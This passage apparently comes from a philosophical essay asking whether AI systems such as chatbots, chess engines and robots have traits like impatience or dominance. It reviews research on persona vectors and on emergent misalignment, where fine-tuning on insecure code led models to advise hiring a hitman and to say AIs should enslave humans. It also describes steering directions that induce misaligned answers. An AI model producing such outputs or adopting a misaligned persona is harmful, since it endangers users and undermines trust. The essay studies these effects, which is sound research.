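Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report in *The Persona Selection Model* that adding the vectors for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy produces the corresponding behaviour. Instructions and training data can also shift a model along the same directions. This evidence identifies something inside the model that helps to cause several habits, which goes further than showing that they occur together.

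*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods to map 275 roles and 240 traits in three models. For one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, "patient" was among the five traits closest to the model's default character. This means that Llama's activations when it answers normally resemble its activations when it answers as a patient character would, but it does not show that Llama would wait for a larger reward.

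Human writing probably explains much of this structure. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that trait directions in a language model relate to each other much as traits do in people's impressions of personality, with warmth and competence as the main dimensions. *PERSONA* (2026) finds that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, and suggests this is because writers often describe anxious people as inattentive. A model could therefore link two traits because writers do, whether or not the traits occur together in people.

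The default character is also not very steady. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and measured how far each model drifted from its default character. The models stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks but drifted in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this measure. As Mischel stressed, people's manner also depends on who they are with, but few people are so heavily influenced by the last thing someone said to them.

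### Training on one task that changes many

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a more surprising kind of transfer, which they first reported in 2025. They trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and said that AIs should enslave humans.

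On eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before the training. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, and for GPT-4o it was only 6% on a broader set of 48.

The control experiments make this look like a trait. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Similarly, we would infer that a programmer who secretly leaves holes in a client's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but we would not infer this about a teacher who writes the same code for a lesson.

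Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect. The same paper finds that models can learn to misbehave on the training task alone, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution.

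Studies from the summer of 2026 disagree about whether the training brings out a single underlying character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones before any harmful training. Removing these directions during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones changed nothing. The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the same intervention stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Stronger evidence comes from adding the directions to the model without any harmful training, which produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

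Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast with educational code. In this smaller model, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test question lay from the harmful training examples. The trained model's answers tended to be less evil for questions further from those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed almost no such pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08.

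The four instructed models behind that average varied widely, with correlations from −0.66 to +0.69. In one model, Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a pattern as the training did. A tendency can also weaken in unfamiliar situations and still be a trait. Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own "misalignment direction" cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. If both kinds of training had produced the same evil character, removing either direction should have reduced misaligned answers.

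The effect also depends on details that should not matter much to a person's character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that, with the same data, one training method moved a model towards the misaligned persona and another moved it away. Malice in these models is therefore an inconsistent trait at best, though it extends well beyond the task that produced it.

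### Why a chess engine cannot show the same thing

The experiment by Betley and colleagues trains a model on one task and tests it on unrelated tasks. A chess engine produces only moves and evaluations of positions, so we can train it to grab pawns too early, but we cannot then ask it for medical advice. Because the experiment could not show transfer between tasks in a chess engine, the absence of transfer is not evidence that the engine lacks a trait.

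The closest available experiment would use only chess. We would train one engine to grab pawns in openings where it should wait, and a second, as a control, to grab pawns in openings where doing so is correct. We would then test whether each engine also rushes to exchange queens in the endgame. If only the first engine starts to rush its endgames, the training has produced something broader than a habit of taking pawns, which we could call impatience at chess.

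Openings and endgames are more similar to each other than code and marriage advice are, so someone persuaded by Shevlin's argument about breadth may not count this as transfer.

### Playing a role

Even if a chatbot shows the same traits across tasks, those traits may not belong to the chatbot. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. A language model continues text, so if the text is a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the model will probably produce what such an assistant would say next. We can then call the assistant patient, as we call Hamlet indecisive, without attributing patience to the model.

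They add that the model does not settle on one character in advance. Suppose it plays twenty questions and says it has thought of an object. When the player gives up, it names one that fits all its earlier answers. If the player asks it to regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well, because it never had a particular one in mind. On this view, a conversation also begins with many possible characters, and each reply rules some out. We could check for a trait by regenerating replies too. If a chatbot snaps at a user, but 95 of 100 regenerated replies are gentle, "irritable" describes the reply better than it describes the chatbot.

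But a role seems to need someone to play it. An actor who plays Hamlet has her own beliefs and intentions, and we can say she is only playing an indecisive man because she may be decisive herself. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a language model has any such private self, and say that it is "role play all the way down". This weakens the comparison with acting, because if they are right, the model has no temperament of its own to contrast with the character's.

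Chalmers draws a stronger conclusion, which Berger and Dung (2026) discuss in *Mask or Mind?*. He argues that a system that never drops a character has that character's mental states, at least in the sense in which having a mental state depends on how well attributing it predicts behaviour. Nobody knows how persistent a character has to be for this to apply. The drift that Lu and colleagues measured suggests that current chatbots sometimes drop their characters, though they may keep them up well enough during an afternoon of coding.

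Marks and colleagues describe several views of what, if anything, lies behind the character. One is that the model is an alien creature with goals of its own that wears the assistant as a mask. Another is that it is more like an operating system that runs the assistant as a simulation and has no goals. In an experiment that bears on this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. If the coin landed heads, the model would solve a problem about dice. If it landed tails, the model would write a program to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the version not yet trained as an assistant usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

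The assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing. This is some evidence against the view that the preferences belong only to a character who speaks when it is the assistant's turn. It is weaker evidence of a hidden player, since training a model to avoid harmful text might make it avoid such text wherever it appears. Another experiment, which Berger and Dung cite, suggests that preferences do depend on the character. A pattern of activations that seems to track how much a model likes a task responded strongly to mathematics when the model was acting as an assistant, and to writing a fraudulent email when it was acting as an evil character.

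Berger and Dung suggest testing whether a system's behaviour depends more on incentives or on information about the character it is playing. To test for impatience, we could offer a chatbot a choice between rewards now and later, and vary both the size of the later reward and the description of the character. If the description affects its choices more than the size of the reward does, the impatience belongs to the character.

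None of this has much bearing on a chess engine. An engine that learned by playing against itself had no characters in its training, and it does not choose moves by predicting what a character would play. Marks and colleagues say that whatever agency such systems have cannot come from personas, because they were not first trained on human text. One can still deny that the engine is impatient on the grounds that it feels nothing or does too little, but not on the grounds that it is only pretending.

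A program trained to predict Ana's moves would be an exception. If it grabbed pawns because Ana does, it would make sense to call the impatience hers and say the program was imitating it. Conversely, Shanahan and colleagues allow that the distinction between model and character may start to break down in models trained as assistants. They wrote about models trained only to predict text.

### Cases that separate the four differences

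Since the four differences usually come together, the most informative systems are those that have some and lack others.

| System | Many kinds of task | Plans towards goals | Learned from human writing | Model of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that searches ahead | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pricing algorithm | No | Only through its training | No | No |
| Language model before assistant training | Yes | No | Yes | No steady one |
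| Robot trained on many physical tasks without language | Yes | Yes | No | Of its body at most |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text, has broad abilities and has learned a lot about human psychology from human writing. Suppose we give one the openings of 100 stories in which a character can take £50 today or £100 next month, and the character takes the £50 in 90% of the continuations when the opening describes them as hasty and in 10% when it describes them as calm. We can then predict the choice well from the opening, and knowing which model wrote the continuation adds almost nothing. The model can portray impatience in detail without being impatient, so breadth and training on human writing are not enough to justify attributing such a trait to it.

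A base model can still have lasting tendencies. Betley and colleagues trained one on insecure code, and it too began to give misaligned answers, although they had to write their questions as parts of a web program because the model answered everything with code. Training on this narrow task was enough to give the model a steady tendency, which it had lacked before.

Suppose a robot has learned by trial and error, without any text, to stack boxes, open doors and pour water. It lets go of boxes before they are balanced, pulls at doors before the latch is free and spills water by pouring too fast. Someone who had seen the first two habits could use "impatient" to predict the third. The word would describe a real common cause if one low discount factor produced all three habits, but not if the robot's motors were simply too quick. An engineer could find out which was the case without asking whether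 the robot had learned anything from people, so human writing is not necessary for a tendency that spans very different tasks.

A self-description can produce a disposition. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Telling a model that it is impatient might make it impatient in the same way. But a trait can exist without a self-description, or alongside an inaccurate one. Mary is self-centred without believing it, and the chatbots that Contreras studied described their own guardedness inaccurately.

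### Impatience and dominance

The cases suggest that impatience depends on planning towards goals, if planning includes training that takes later rewards into account. The pricing algorithms can give up later gains for earlier ones, even though they lack breadth, language and self-description. A chess engine would do the same if its search gave less weight to later gains. The base model does not, despite its breadth.

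Training on human writing matters only for people who think impatience requires irritation. Marks and colleagues note that language models sometimes express frustration when a task goes badly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing *Pokémon* and apparently reasoned worse when it did. No chess engine does this. But a model trained on what frustrated people write would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they are poor evidence of irritation.

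The result for dominance is more mixed. The agents that learned to play Chicken formed stable hierarchies without breadth, planning or human writing, but they needed a way to recognise one another. Recognising others is not one of the four differences, and it would not help a very capable general-purpose agent that met a new stranger every time.

Human writing is one source from which a machine can get a *domineering* character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found internal features that could make well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62% of their answers. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This may be why a model trained on insecure code writes that AIs should rule the world. Betley and colleagues describe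 its misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so the model writes about domination without trying to achieve it, unlike the Chicken players, which pursue domination but don't write about it.

Breadth matters more for calling an agent domineering than for calling it impatient. To call an agent domineering in general, rather than only in the game of Chicken, we would want to see it also insist on its own way in negotiations or shared work, even when giving way would earn it more. Only a system that does several kinds of task can be tested for that.
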